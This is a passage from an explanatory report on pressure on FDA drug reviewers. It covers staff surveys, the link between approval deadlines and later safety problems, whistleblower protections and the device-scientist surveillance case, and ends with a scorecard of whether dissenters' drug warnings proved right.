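| Exclusion from meetings | Managers removed Mosholder's trial analysis from an agenda; the FDA did not tell a committee about the problems with Study 3014 | Managers ordered an objecting scientist to present Study 3014 |
| Edited documents | An FDA lawyer proposed unmarked cuts to Mosholder's statement; a supervisor offered him different conclusions; he refused both | Managers pressed Ross to soften his review |
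| Leak inquiries | Internal affairs agents interviewed Mosholder | The FDA investigated Misbin over internal documents |
| Reprimands and threats | None | Superiors reprimanded Johann-Liang; von Eschenbach warned staff that they could be "traded from the team"; the FDA threatened to dismiss Misbin |
| Loss of duties | None | Johann-Liang lost responsibility for Avandia; the FDA took Gueriguian off the Rezulin review |

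The evidence is strongest on how managers handled findings and weakest on how they treated staff, partly because agendas and emails leave a record, while remarks in meetings and oral reprimands may not. Congress also examined Mosholder's case within months, when it could easily obtain the emails and question the people involved under oath.

Some of these actions can be legitimate. A supervisor may suggest different wording, and an agency has to protect companies' trade secrets. Their legitimacy depends on whether the dissenter can refuse and whether decision-makers still learn of the disagreement. Mosholder could refuse to change his report, but he could not present his full analysis to the February committee.

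## How common was pressure on reviewers, and did deadlines cause it?

The disputes over antidepressants, Ketek, Avandia and Rezulin became public because someone complained or Congress investigated, so they cannot show how many other reviewers had similar experiences. Several organisations have tried to measure this by surveying FDA scientists.

### The government's survey of 2002

The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, ran the first large survey. The drug centre's director had asked for a study of how the centre reviewed new drugs. Investigators invited an estimated 846 staff to take an anonymous online survey, and 401 (47%) did. According to HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Review Process for New Drug Applications* (2003), 18% said they had felt pressure to approve a drug, or to recommend approval, despite reservations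 about its safety, efficacy or quality. Fox News' *Survey* reported that 63 people said yes and 297 said no.

Those 360 answers came from fewer than half of the 846 people invited. The true share could be anywhere from about 7% (63 out of 846), if nobody else had felt pressure, to 65%, if everybody else had. Neither extreme is likely, but it is hard to say whether 18% is too high or too low. People with a grievance may have been keener to answer, but the drug centre hosted the survey on its internal network, and the investigators acknowledged that some staff may not have responded for fear of being identified.

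The question also covered a reviewer's whole time at the agency. If each of the 360 had worked on ten applications, and the 63 had each felt pressure once, that would be less than 2% of their reviews. The survey did not establish who applied the pressure or whether the drugs later proved harmful. A reviewer whose manager had only argued for approval could have answered yes.

A smaller survey gives firmer evidence that staff were reluctant to disagree. In September 2000 the drug centre surveyed a random sample of 188 reviewers, and 72% replied. A third of those who replied did not feel comfortable expressing differing opinions. Even if everyone who did not reply felt comfortable, about 24% of the sample did not.

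### Two accounts of the same answers

The inspector general's summary, published in March 2003, listed reviewers' confidence in the FDA's decisions among the strengths of the process, citing the 78% who were confident in decisions about whether drugs worked. The equivalent figure for safety, 64%, appeared only in the body of the report, as did the 18% who had felt pressure and the 66% who were at best "somewhat confident" that the FDA adequately monitored drugs already on sale. The summary did mention that 21% saw little or no room for differing scientific opinions.

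In December 2004, a month after Graham's testimony, the Union of Concerned Scientists and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that supports government staff, released the answers to every question. PEER had obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act. PEER's *FDA Scientists Issued Early Warnings on Drug Approvals* led with the 66% and called the survey "previously unpublished", although the most striking figures had been in print for 21 months. The newly published answers showed that 38% thought the FDA had adequate procedures for scientific disagreements only to a small extent or not at all.

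The campaigners also emphasized the negative side of the results, reporting that 36% of scientists lacked confidence in safety decisions rather than that 64% had it. Most of that 36% were "somewhat confident", and only 5% of respondents had no confidence at all. An FDA spokesman, Brad Stone, thought the survey confirmed that reviewers believed in the agency's decisions. The 66% figure mostly reflected the opinion of scientists who did other work, since only 12 of the 401 respondents listed the monitoring of drugs on sale as their field.

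Still, the summary omitted the figures that mattered most after Vioxx. It reported that most reviewers trusted the FDA to judge whether drugs worked, but not that they had less confidence in the agency on safety and even less on monitoring.

### The Union of Concerned Scientists' surveys

In 2006 the Union of Concerned Scientists and PEER sent their own survey to 5,918 FDA scientists, and 997 replied. One question was whether anyone had asked them, for non-scientific reasons, to "inappropriately exclude or alter" facts or findings in the agency's scientific documents. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *2006 UCS and PEER Survey of U.S. Food and Drug Administration Scientists* (2006), 10 people answered "frequently", 59 "occasionally" and 76 "seldom".

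Press reports, such as LabOnline's *Survey finds FDA scientists pressured to exclude and alter findings* (2006), described these 145 people as 18.4% of respondents. That percentage leaves out 178 people who answered "not applicable". Including them lowers it to 15%, or 7% if we count only those who had received such requests more than seldom. If no one outside the 997 had received one, the 145 would be about 2.5% of all the scientists invited.

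Other answers concerned the agency as a whole. About 47% knew of cases in which commercial interests had improperly changed an FDA decision or tried to, although hundreds of respondents could have had the same notorious dispute in mind. 81% thought the public would be better served if the FDA's system for monitoring products on sale had more independence and authority. Graham had asked the Senate for something similar.

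The FDA called the survey "highly unscientific, with a number of leading questions and innuendo", according to Cohen's newspaper report *Survey Says Scientists Feel Pressured, Which FDA Denies* (2006). A spokeswoman added that nobody knew how many respondents took part in scientific decisions. This objection is strong because the survey went to staff across the whole agency, including those who regulate food and medical devices. The complaint about wording is fair for some questions. Asking people whether they agree that the safety system should be stronger encourages them to say yes, and the word "inappropriately" required respondents to judge a manager's motives. But the question about retaliation was worded in the FDA's favor, and more than a third of respondents still disagreed that they could speak openly within the agency.

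The Union of Concerned Scientists repeated that question, with changes, in later surveys. In Vivo, a trade publication, has compared the answers.

| Survey | Scientists invited | Replies | Could raise concerns without fear of retaliation | Could not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 5,918 | 997 (17%) | 47% | 36% |
| 2011 | 7,043 | 997 (14%) | 53% | 26% |
| 2018 | 9,378 | 354 (3.8%) | 52% | 22% |

In a 2015 survey, 54% felt free to speak and 24% did not. Fear of retaliation seems to have declined after 2006, but the survey wording also changed. The 2006 question was about concerns over public health, while the 2011 question was about the agency's "mission-driven work". The middle option changed from "no opinion" in 2006 to "do not know" in 2015 and neither agreeing nor disagreeing in 2018. Between 2006 and 2018, the share who felt free to speak rose by only five percentage points, while the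 share who chose the middle option grew from 17% to 25%. Some of the apparent decline in fear may therefore reflect more people choosing the middle option.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Voices of Scientists at the FDA* reported that in 2011, 694 respondents thought FDA leaders were as committed to safety as to bringing products to market, up from 476 among the same number of respondents in 2006. But 40% thought business interests had too much influence on final decisions, and fewer than in 2006 thought the agency's actions matched its scientific findings.

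By 2018 the response rate was so low that the percentages are almost no guide to the FDA as a whole. Those who replied were fairly positive, with 65% saying their direct supervisors consistently stood behind scientists who took defensible but politically contentious positions (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2019). One anonymous respondent described the older problem, writing that the emphasis on approving drugs "leads to pressure to downplay safety information".

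Later surveys provide little evidence about drug reviewers. *Top Three Findings from the Latest UCS Survey of Federal Scientists* (Desikan, 2023) reports that the Union of Concerned Scientists wrote to more than 46,000 scientists at six federal agencies in autumn 2022. Respondents were more positive about their workplaces than in any earlier round, but that result pools all six agencies. The mood had changed by the first year of the second Trump administration, when the organisation behind the Best Places to Work rankings surveyed federal staff and described a workforce that had been "systemically harassed". That survey covered the government in general and did not measure pressure to approve drugs.

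Two other recent surveys are closer to the FDA's field, but neither covered FDA staff. POZ (2026) published results from 433 current and 191 former staff of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, recruited partly through LinkedIn and professional networks. In a BioCentury (2025) survey of the drug industry, respondents praised FDA staff but thought political leaders were undercutting them.

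### Deadlines and disagreement

In the 2002 survey, 58% of respondents thought the six-month target for priority reviews was too short, and 25% said the same of the ten-month target for standard reviews. Priority reviews are for drugs that promise a significant improvement on existing ones. Among staff with at least five years at the FDA, 40% said the process had become worse at allowing in-depth, science-based reviews. In interviews, though, reviewers said they did not believe they were ignoring key information to meet the targets.

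The targets that came with user fees required a decision by a certain date, but that decision could be a refusal, so a deadline alone doesn't explain why anyone would press a reviewer to approve a drug. A deadline can, however, discourage disagreement. The HHS Office of Inspector General suggested that reviewers might keep quiet for fear of slowing a review, and noted that the FDA's dispute procedures had no time limits. When the office's investigators examined the files of 15 drugs with new active ingredients approved in fiscal year 2001, they found one documented disagreement.

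Several reviewers estimated that planning and holding an advisory committee meeting to get outside advice took about two months. In 1998, 12 of the 30 newly approved drugs with new active ingredients had gone to a committee, but in 2001 only 5 of 24 had. Managers said the targets could discourage these meetings. Talks with companies over labels also ran late. For the 15 drugs, companies submitted 27% of their label amendments in the last two weeks of the review.

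The investigators did not look for harm to the public and reported no evidence of any. Researchers looking for such harm had to follow the drugs after approval.

### Withdrawals before and after user fees

If faster reviews led the FDA to approve more unsafe drugs, a larger share of approved drugs should later leave the market. In its 2002 study of user fees, GAO compared drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA approved in the eight years before the fees began and the eight years after. Companies had withdrawn 6 of the earlier 193 for safety reasons (3.10%) and 9 of the later 259 (3.47%). At the earlier rate, the second period would have had eight withdrawals, one fewer than it did.

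The figures for shorter periods were more alarming. The withdrawal rate was 1.56% for drugs approved from 1993 to 1996 and 5.34% for those approved from 1997 to 2000, after Congress had tightened the targets. FDA officials reasonably objected that the numbers were too small to support this comparison. The percentages represent two of 128 drugs and seven of 131. If chance alone divided nine withdrawals between two equal groups, a split at least that uneven would happen about 18% of the time. GAO accepted that small numbers could affect the rates but stood by its analysis.

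As the deadlines came in, Americans were also taking more medicines, and the United States was increasingly the first country to approve new ones, so the FDA could less often learn from harm abroad. Comparing two periods cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effect of faster reviews.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues made a better comparison by looking only at drugs approved under the deadline system. They asked whether drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had more problems later. Their first results appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. Of 97 drugs approved near the deadline, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or received a boxed warning, compared with 3% of 216 others, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under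 Deadlines Set by Congress*.

The FDA disputed the data, saying that its own records of approval times differed and that it could not reproduce the results. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of the drug centre, said the FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. In Carpenter's data, fewer than a third were approved in that window. One possible reason for the difference is that a company whose application failed could resubmit it and start a new clock, while Carpenter's team counted from the first submission. The FDA would then treat a drug approved on the last day of its second review as on deadline, but Carpenter's team would treat it as long overdue.

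That July, Carpenter admitted errors, including four or five missing boxed warnings, but said the FDA had "missed a whole bunch" too. He released his raw data and a 151-page memo. In the corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

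The finding held, but the ratio fell from more than four to about three. This result also depended on few drugs, roughly 13 in one group and 11 in the other. The dispute over approval dates mattered so much because moving five of the 13 to the other group would have made the rates about 10% and 7%.

In a later and longer analysis, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first tested whether deadlines changed the timing of approvals, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Among priority drugs still awaiting approval, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. There was no such peak before deadlines existed. For standard drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month while the deadline was 12 months and moved to the tenth when the deadline became 10 months, which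 is hard to explain by anything except the deadline.

The evidence on safety is less precise. Among 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, those approved near the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The published standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of about 1.2 to 8.7 and 1.5 to 32, respectively. The estimates adjust for disease, company experience, year and priority status. The researchers also found support for the main finding when they matched drugs with similar characteristics and, separately, when they compared near-deadline drugs with drugs approved after a similar time before deadlines existed.

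Janet Woodcock, who then ran the drug centre, denied that deadlines affected safety. "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready," she said, calling the deadlines "guidelines". The FDA added that the official directing new-drug reviews had told managers earlier that year that they could miss a deadline if necessary. But Congress had tied the renewal of user fees to the agency's record on deadlines, and the peaks show that staff took the deadlines seriously.

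### Telling haste from other explanations

Even a reliable link between deadlines and later harm would not prove that haste caused the harm. Drugs approved by the first deadline may differ from those approved later, some of which went through a second review with more data from the company. The type of drug also matters. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* notes that drugs approved through the FDA's faster routes need safety action more often than others. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, a study of medicines for rare diseases, cites similar results for accelerated approval and for shorter approval times. In such cases the problem may be limited evidence at approval, which a reviewer could not fix by spending two more months on the same file.

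One way around this problem is to study deadlines unrelated to the drug. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) examined approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.6% of them, more than twice what an even spread across the year would give. Approvals also surged at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges had more reported hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially the drugs approved most quickly. The researchers attribute this pattern to "desk-clearing", in which officials hurry to finish work before a natural break.

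This strengthens the case for haste, because a holiday does not make a drug more dangerous. It does not rule out other explanations, such as the timing of applications. Companies choose when to apply, and an American application filed in February has a ten-month deadline in December. But application timing is less likely to explain the whole pattern, because holidays differ between countries. If officials are hurrying to clear their desks before holidays, abolishing the user-fee deadlines would remove only part of the problem.

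The change in the review deadline from 12 months to ten allows another test. If rushed reviews cause safety problems, the excess of problems should have moved from drugs approved in the twelfth month to those approved in the tenth, as the peak in approvals did. But the corrected 2008 data include only about two dozen severe problems, so this test could easily miss a real effect. A randomized trial would be more convincing. The FDA could give randomly chosen applications two extra months and compare how those drugs fared with the rest.

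Researchers could learn more from the FDA's own files. In 2003 the inspector general recommended that the agency re-examine recent reviews to see whether staff had been able to do thorough work, and track the time they spent on each part of an application. With such records, independent reviewers could check, for each drug that later proved harmful, whether the danger was visible in the original data, whether anyone had raised it, and whether that person had run out of time or been told to drop the concern.

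## What protects FDA staff who report concerns outside the agency?

FDA staff who cannot persuade their managers of a danger can report it to Congress, an inspector general or the press. The main law protecting them is the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which Congress strengthened in 2012. It covers most federal civil servants, but not drug company employees. FDA staff can use it to challenge a punishment such as dismissal, but not to reverse the scientific decision they objected to.

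### How a retaliation claim works

Suppose a reviewer tells a Senate committee that managers hid deaths from an advisory committee, and two months later her supervisor takes away her main duties. She must first show that she made a protected disclosure, meaning that she reasonably believed her information showed a breach of law or regulation, gross mismanagement or waste, an abuse of authority, or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Her belief can be reasonable even if it is wrong, as long as an outsider who knew the same facts could have reached the same conclusion.

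The Whistleblower Protection Act does not specify whom employees must tell. Courts have applied it to disclosures to the press as well as to Congress, according to a legal appendix in HHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Computer Monitoring of Certain Employees* (2014). But it does not protect a disclosure that another law specifically prohibits. FDA reviewers work with companies' trade secrets, and the food and drug law makes it a crime to give these to a journalist, but not to Congress. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that only a statute, not an agency's own regulations, can remove protection in this way.

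A reviewer who faces retaliation can take her complaint to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation across the government. If it agrees with her, it asks the FDA to undo the harm. If the FDA refuses, the Special Counsel can bring the case before the Merit Systems Protection Board, a three-member tribunal that can order an agency to reinstate or compensate an employee. She can go to the Board herself if the Special Counsel closes her case or takes more than 120 days. Staff who have lost their jobs can usually appeal to the Board directly.

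She then has to show that her disclosure probably contributed to the loss of her duties. Evidence that her supervisor knew about it and acted soon afterwards can be enough. The FDA must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have removed her duties anyway.

These rules favour the employee on paper, but claims that reach the courts have rarely succeeded. The Government Accountability Project, the group that advised Graham, counted three wins for whistleblowers in more than 200 appeal decisions between 1994 and 2012. That count leaves out settlements, so it understates how often whistleblowers get relief. In one case, the Office of Special Counsel found that the Army had retaliated against a doctor who had reported dangers to staff and the public. When the Army declined to correct the retaliation, the Special Counsel took the case to the Board. The Army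 missed the deadline to respond, lost by default and then settled. In announcing the doctor's relief in 2024, the Special Counsel said the retaliation had lasted years.

Delay can also defeat a good claim. From January 2017 to March 2022 the Board had too few members to issue final decisions.

### Why scientific disagreements fit the law badly

The Act protects employees best when they report something plainly improper, such as a falsified document. A reviewer who thinks a drug's risks exceed its benefits is usually objecting to how a manager with the authority to decide weighed the evidence. The 2012 amendment excludes communications about lawful policy decisions from protection unless the employee reasonably believes they reveal one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing or danger.

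The reviewer must therefore usually rely on the "substantial and specific danger" clause. Judges applying it consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A cluster of deaths from liver failure could easily meet this test. A possible 50% increase in heart attacks would meet it much less easily if the study's confidence interval includes no increase, even though such an increase could harm more people.

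The 2012 amendment did help scientists. It protected reports that someone was distorting or suppressing research, provided that the employee reasonably believed this would lead to a breach of law, a danger to the public or similar harm. Mosholder's removal from the antidepressant agenda would fit that description better than his disagreement with Katz about the data. The amendment also covered disclosures that staff make as part of their ordinary work. Courts had previously left these unprotected, which was a serious gap for safety reviewers, whose job is to report danger.

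### The medical-device scientists

On 14 October 2008, eight doctors and scientists at the FDA's medical device centre, which is separate from its drug centre, wrote to John Dingell, chair of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. They alleged that managers had "ordered, intimidated and coerced" experts to change their reviews, and that complaining to the FDA's commissioner had made little difference. Canterbury (2014), of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, described the sequence of events in testimony to Congress.

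On 7 January 2009, nine scientists sent a similar letter to President-elect Barack Obama's transition team. One of their examples was software that marks possible breast cancers on X-ray images. FDA experts had recommended five times since 2006 against approving such devices without valid evidence, according to Orr's *FDA Scientists Ask Obama to Restructure Drug Agency*, a repost of a *Wall Street Journal* article. The article also said that leaders of both parties on Dingell's committee had told the FDA they had "compelling evidence of serious wrongdoing".

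Internal documents then began to appear in the press. Within a week, *The New York Times* published details of an application that the company iCAD had submitted in confidence, and iCAD complained. In March the FDA's acting commissioner emailed staff to warn that they could face discipline or criminal liability for disclosing confidential information. Grassley told him to correct the record if he had meant to frighten people out of speaking up.

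In October 2009 another reporter read an internal review to FDA officials over the telephone. The device centre checked its electronic files and found that one scientist had opened the relevant ones without a valid reason. The following March, *The New York Times* quoted the same scientist in an article on the radiation risks of CT scans. The article also described a confidential application from GE Healthcare, and the company asked the FDA to investigate.

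GE's letter reached the centre's managers on 21 April 2010. The next day, a contractor secretly installed monitoring software on the scientist's work laptop. The software took a screenshot every few seconds and recorded every keystroke. A second program copied the laptop's hard drive and any personal memory stick plugged into it. Managers wanted to know whether he was leaking company secrets and whether he was writing reviews in his colleagues' names.

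In May the inspector general declined to investigate the leak, noting that the FDA had offered no evidence of a crime and that whistleblower law might apply. The monitoring continued, and by the end of June it covered four more scientists. In a report from early that month, a contractor sorted the people in the scientists' correspondence into groups. One group, labelled "ancillary", included a member of Congress and congressional staff, and another consisted of journalists.

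The centre's managers believed they had proof of leaks, and in 2011 they apologised to several companies, but federal prosecutors declined to bring charges. By October 2011 four of the five scientists had lost their jobs, though the FDA temporarily took one of them back in 2012.

### What the files and the investigators revealed

In January 2012 *The Washington Post* reported that the scientists were suing. The scale of the monitoring became clear on 14 July, when *The New York Times* described nearly 80,000 files that a contractor handling the FDA's legal documents had accidentally put online. *Pressure Mounts on FDA Over Surveillance Scandal* (Gaffney, 2012) reported the angry response in Congress. According to Canterbury, the FDA had collected messages to congressional staff, to her own organisation and to the Special Counsel, as well as drafts of the scientists' complaints with editing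 notes in the margins.

A February 2014 review by the HHS Office of Inspector General found that the FDA had good reason to suspect leaks, because news articles had cited internal documents and named agency scientists. A notice at every logon told staff they had no right to privacy on the system. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had used the scientists' passwords or set up the monitoring specifically to capture messages to Congress.

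But the investigators also found no evidence that the FDA had considered any other method, or had asked its lawyers beforehand whether this one was legal. Grassley had said in 2012 that the general counsel's office authorised the monitoring in writing. The only legal analysis the investigators received was an unfinished memo from several weeks after the monitoring began. The FDA had no policy on monitoring staff until September 2013, when it began to require senior managers' approval, legal advice and a narrow scope.

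Having no plan to spy on Congress is a weak defence, because software that photographs everything on a whistleblower's screen will capture protected messages whatever its users intend. The centre's director also knew that the law did not entirely support him. When a colleague told him that information was leaving the agency, he said he understood that staff could give the press confidential company information about urgent dangers the FDA was ignoring.

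In June 2012 the Special Counsel warned all federal agencies that monitoring designed to target protected disclosures was "highly problematic". That wording could allow monitoring for another stated purpose, such as finding a leak, even if it captures the same messages.

### The lawsuit and the scientific complaint

In *Hardy v. Hamburg*, six current and former FDA scientists sued the agency for violating their constitutional rights. In September 2014, more than four years after the FDA began monitoring them, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed every claim without deciding whether the agency had retaliated. He called the allegations "troubling" if true. But he treated the monitoring as a form of discipline, so most of the claims had to go through the Special Counsel first, and that investigation was still open. His reasoning could help later whistleblowers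 argue that surveillance is itself a punishment.

Paul Hardy, for whom the case is named, had an additional problem because he was an officer of the Public Health Service, a uniformed service whose members sometimes work at the FDA. Federal News Network's *OSC comes to defense of two federal whistleblowers* (2011) reported that after three years of good evaluations, he received a bad one when he spoke to the press about a breast-cancer screening device. The Board put his dismissal on hold after the Special Counsel asked it to intervene, according to Whistleblower Network News' *MSPB Approves Stay for FDA Whistleblower* (2011). The Board later concluded that the Act did not cover uniformed officers.

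Grassley persuaded Congress to close this gap in July 2012. The judge agreed that Hardy had no statutory protection when he sued, which would normally have let him bring constitutional claims in court. But Congress had since given him an administrative remedy, so he had to use that instead.

The scientists' original complaint about the devices followed a separate route. An employee can report wrongdoing or danger to the Special Counsel even without claiming retaliation. The Special Counsel sends such matters to the head of the agency concerned instead of investigating them itself, then judges whether the agency's report is complete and appears reasonable.

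One scientist had objected to GE software for examining the colon with CT scans. The FDA had cleared the software through a quick route for devices similar to those already on sale. The scientist argued that screening healthy people with it was a new purpose that required a full review, because the radiation could cause cancer. The FDA wrote in its report that an earlier device already had clearance for that purpose. The scientist also thought the maker of a digital mammography device had not shown that the device could detect certain cancers. The FDA called the data behind this concern "highly subjective".

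The Special Counsel accepted these answers in October 2015 (Brennan, 2015, *US Special Counsel Finds FDA Whistleblower's Device Approval Concerns Unsubstantiated*). The inspector general found some documents missing from the approval files but did not judge the approvals themselves. The scientist may well have been wrong about both devices, but the FDA had itself assessed the accusation that its judgement was poor, and nobody at the Special Counsel could repeat the scientific review.

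### Congress and the other outlets

Senator Grassley took up the cases of FDA dissenters from Graham to the device scientists. A congressional committee can demand documents, question officials under oath and publish what it finds. It is also the safest place for staff to disclose information that includes a company's trade secrets.

A 1912 law bars interference with a federal employee's right to give Congress information, but its force is doubtful. In *Hardy v. Hamburg*, the government argued that individuals cannot sue under it. The scientists who sued did not contest the point, and the judge dismissed the claim. An employee who goes to Congress therefore depends heavily on a member's sustained interest, and Congress cannot reinstate anyone by holding a hearing.

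| Outlet | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Compel documents and testimony; change the law | Members choose which cases to pursue |
| Inspector general | Investigate misconduct inside the department | Can recommend action but not order it |
| Press | Warn the public quickly | Disclosing trade secrets to a journalist is a crime |
| Legal-aid groups | Advise on what is safe to disclose; represent staff | Cannot compel an agency to do anything |

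The inspector general's office was only partly helpful to the device scientists. It twice refused FDA requests to investigate leaks, and prosecutors declined to act on a third request. But the office also reviewed the scientists' complaints of retaliation twice and did not substantiate them. Canterbury objected that the first review had looked for crimes, although retaliation usually isn't one, and that the second had relied almost entirely on files from the first.

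Legal-aid groups can help most before employees speak out, while they can still choose a lawful outlet. These groups can also check an agency's accusations, as the Government Accountability Project did when FDA managers phoned it about Graham. Lawyers from another such group, the National Whistleblowers Center, represented the device scientists.

### Changes since 2025

Federal employees need the Special Counsel and the Board to be willing to rule against the current administration. The law allowed the president to remove the Special Counsel and Board members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In February 2025, President Donald Trump dismissed Special Counsel Hampton Dellinger and Board member Cathy Harris without citing any of these reasons. His administration argued that the president must be able to remove officials who exercise executive power.

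Dellinger gave up his legal challenge in March, after an appeals court let his dismissal take effect. In May the Supreme Court allowed Harris's removal to stand while her case continued. The Board again had too few members to decide appeals until October 2025. An official whom any president can fire at any time has a reason to avoid rulings that embarrass the administration.

The administration also created Schedule Policy/Career, a category with weaker job protection for career posts that influence policy. People in these posts lose the right to notice before dismissal and the right to appeal to the Board, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026). They also lose access to the Special Counsel, because the law on retaliation excludes such posts. Their own agencies will enforce the ban on punishing whistleblowers instead, the government's personnel office,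 OPM (2026), said when it issued the final rule in February.

On 3 June 2026 Trump signed an order placing the first posts in the category. The order moved about 8,000 posts, far fewer than the 50,000 first estimated, according to the American Institute of Physics.

The White House order *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026) argues that voters elect a president to carry out a programme and that he relies on senior staff to do it. It also says that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter for seriously poor performance. Agencies must still hire for these posts on merit, not political loyalty. Scott Kupor, who heads the personnel office, said staff remained free to disagree with the president's priorities but not to "actively thwart or undermine" them, according to Federal News Network's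 *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026).

The difficulty of dismissing poor performers is a real problem, but it does not justify sending retaliation complaints to the agency accused of retaliating. POGO's *Congress Can Shield Whistleblowers from Schedule Policy/Career* argues that agencies cannot be trusted to police themselves. The device scientists' case supports that view, since FDA managers kept monitoring them after an outside office raised the question of whistleblower protection. A safety scientist's objection to an approval could also look like an attempt to thwart a president who promised faster approvals.

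Officials said staff in the new category could still go to court over retaliation. It is unclear how much this would help a reviewer. *Hardy v. Hamburg* suggests that judges may hear constitutional claims from staff who have no other remedy. But the Supreme Court held in 2006 that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. Most of what a safety reviewer writes falls under those duties. Unions and PEER, the group that published the 2002 survey answers, are challenging the new category in court.

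### Are FDA reviewers in the new category?

Most FDA reviewers probably keep the older protections, but some senior ones may not. The order lists posts by job description number rather than applying to all reviewers. It covers 400 job titles in the FDA's parent department, according to the Partnership to End Addiction, a charity.

Scientific American's *White House reclassifies federal epidemiologists and other scientists* found "epidemiologist", "health scientist" and "toxicologist" among the reclassified job titles. It also cited a Union of Concerned Scientists count of up to 816 posts across the government that involve independent science or technical work. Neither the titles nor the count shows that the FDA's ordinary drug reviewers have been reclassified.

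Seniority is a better guide to who is exposed. Nextgov's *HHS to start Schedule P/C conversions while withholding details on new RIFs* (2026) reported that in May the department told supervisors to expect the first changes to affect hundreds of staff at GS-15, the top grade of the general pay scale, with more to follow. Staff at this grade usually include senior technical experts, managers and supervisors, according to Arab News' *Trump administration expects to strip hundreds at US health agencies*. Many reviewers who write the first assessment of a drug hold lower grades, so they are less exposed than the division directors who sign those assessments and senior scientists in posts like Graham's.

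## How often did the dissenters turn out to be right?

In written testimony to senators in November 2004, David Graham said that he had recommended withdrawing 12 drugs during his career, and that only two, the acne drug Accutane and the arthritis drug Arava, were still on sale. By his count, ten of the 12 (83%) were no longer sold.

He did not list the 12, but he named ten drugs that he had helped to remove or restrict, including Omniflox, an antibiotic that destroyed red blood cells, and phenylpropanolamine, a decongestant that caused strokes in young women. Adding Accutane and Arava makes 12, so these may be the drugs he meant. If so, the score is slightly too high, because hospitals still used the antibiotic Trovan and the bowel drug Lotronex had returned to the market in 2002.

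### The five drugs Graham named to the senators

At the hearing, Graham said that at least five drugs then on sale needed a serious look. When Senator Jeff Bingaman asked which ones, Graham named Meridia, Crestor, Accutane, Bextra and Serevent, according to the Senate Finance Committee's record. Saying that a drug needs a serious look is a weaker claim than saying it should be withdrawn, and is harder to prove wrong.

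**Bextra** left the market within five months, when the FDA asked its maker to withdraw it over skin reactions and heart risk.

Graham's concerns about **Meridia**, the weight-loss drug, included raised blood pressure and stroke. A trial in about 10,000 people later found heart attacks, strokes and similar events in 11.4% of those on Meridia and 10.0% of those on placebo, and the maker withdrew the drug in October 2010 at the FDA's request. Most of the patients already had heart disease, and the label advised such people not to take the drug, so the result is weaker evidence of risk to healthier users.

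**Serevent**, an asthma inhaler, is a mixed case. Graham believed it made people with asthma more likely to die of the disease. A trial in about 26,000 patients had already found 13 asthma deaths on Serevent and three on placebo, and the label had carried a boxed warning since 2003. In 2010 the FDA told doctors never to use such drugs for asthma without a second medicine to control the disease, usually an inhaled steroid. Large trials later found no extra serious asthma events when patients took the two together, and in 2017 the agency removed the boxed warning from the combined inhalers but kept it on Serevent.

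**Accutane** causes severe birth defects, which nobody disputed. Graham objected that the FDA had let the drug's use among women of child-bearing age rise by almost 250% under a programme meant to prevent pregnancies. He had recommended restricted distribution around 1990, and an advisory committee agreed in 2000. The FDA instead had doctors put a yellow sticker on each prescription to confirm that the patient was not pregnant. In 2006 it required patients, doctors and pharmacies to join a registry, with regular pregnancy tests. The original maker stopped selling Accutane in 2009 for commercial reasons, but generic versions remain available.

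Graham's warning about Crestor, a cholesterol drug, is the clearest mistake. Graham said it was the only drug of its kind that caused acute kidney failure, and that it carried a higher risk of severe muscle injury. Its label does warn about muscle damage, and high doses can put protein in the urine. But in a trial of almost 18,000 people, paid for by its maker, those on Crestor had about half as many heart attacks as those on placebo and no significant excess of muscle or kidney injury. The trial was too small to measure the rarest kind of muscle damage. Crestor and its generic versions are still on sale.

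### The scorecard

| Drug | What the dissenter wanted | What the FDA did | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx | Graham: no use of the high dose | Left both doses on sale | Merck's trial found harm even at the standard dose |
| Rezulin | Misbin: withdrawal | Relied on warnings and liver tests, then asked for withdrawal in 2000 | Warnings had not prevented fatal liver failure |
| Propulsid | New-drug office's medical officer: withdrawal | Changed the label until the company gave up in 2000 | Label changes barely reduced improper prescribing |
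| Arava | Graham and a colleague: withdrawal | Kept it, with stronger warnings | Severe liver injury is real; no proof that it outweighs the benefit |
| Accutane | Graham: restricted distribution, later withdrawal | Required a registry from 2006 | Birth defects never in doubt; withdrawal remains a matter of judgement |
| Bextra | Safety staff: boxed warning | Agreed after five months; sought withdrawal in 2005 | Severe skin reactions and heart risk |
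| Meridia | Graham's team: no good reason to keep selling it | Kept it until 2010 | More heart attacks and strokes in a large trial |
| Crestor | Graham: close scrutiny | Kept it | Large benefit; feared harms mostly not borne out |
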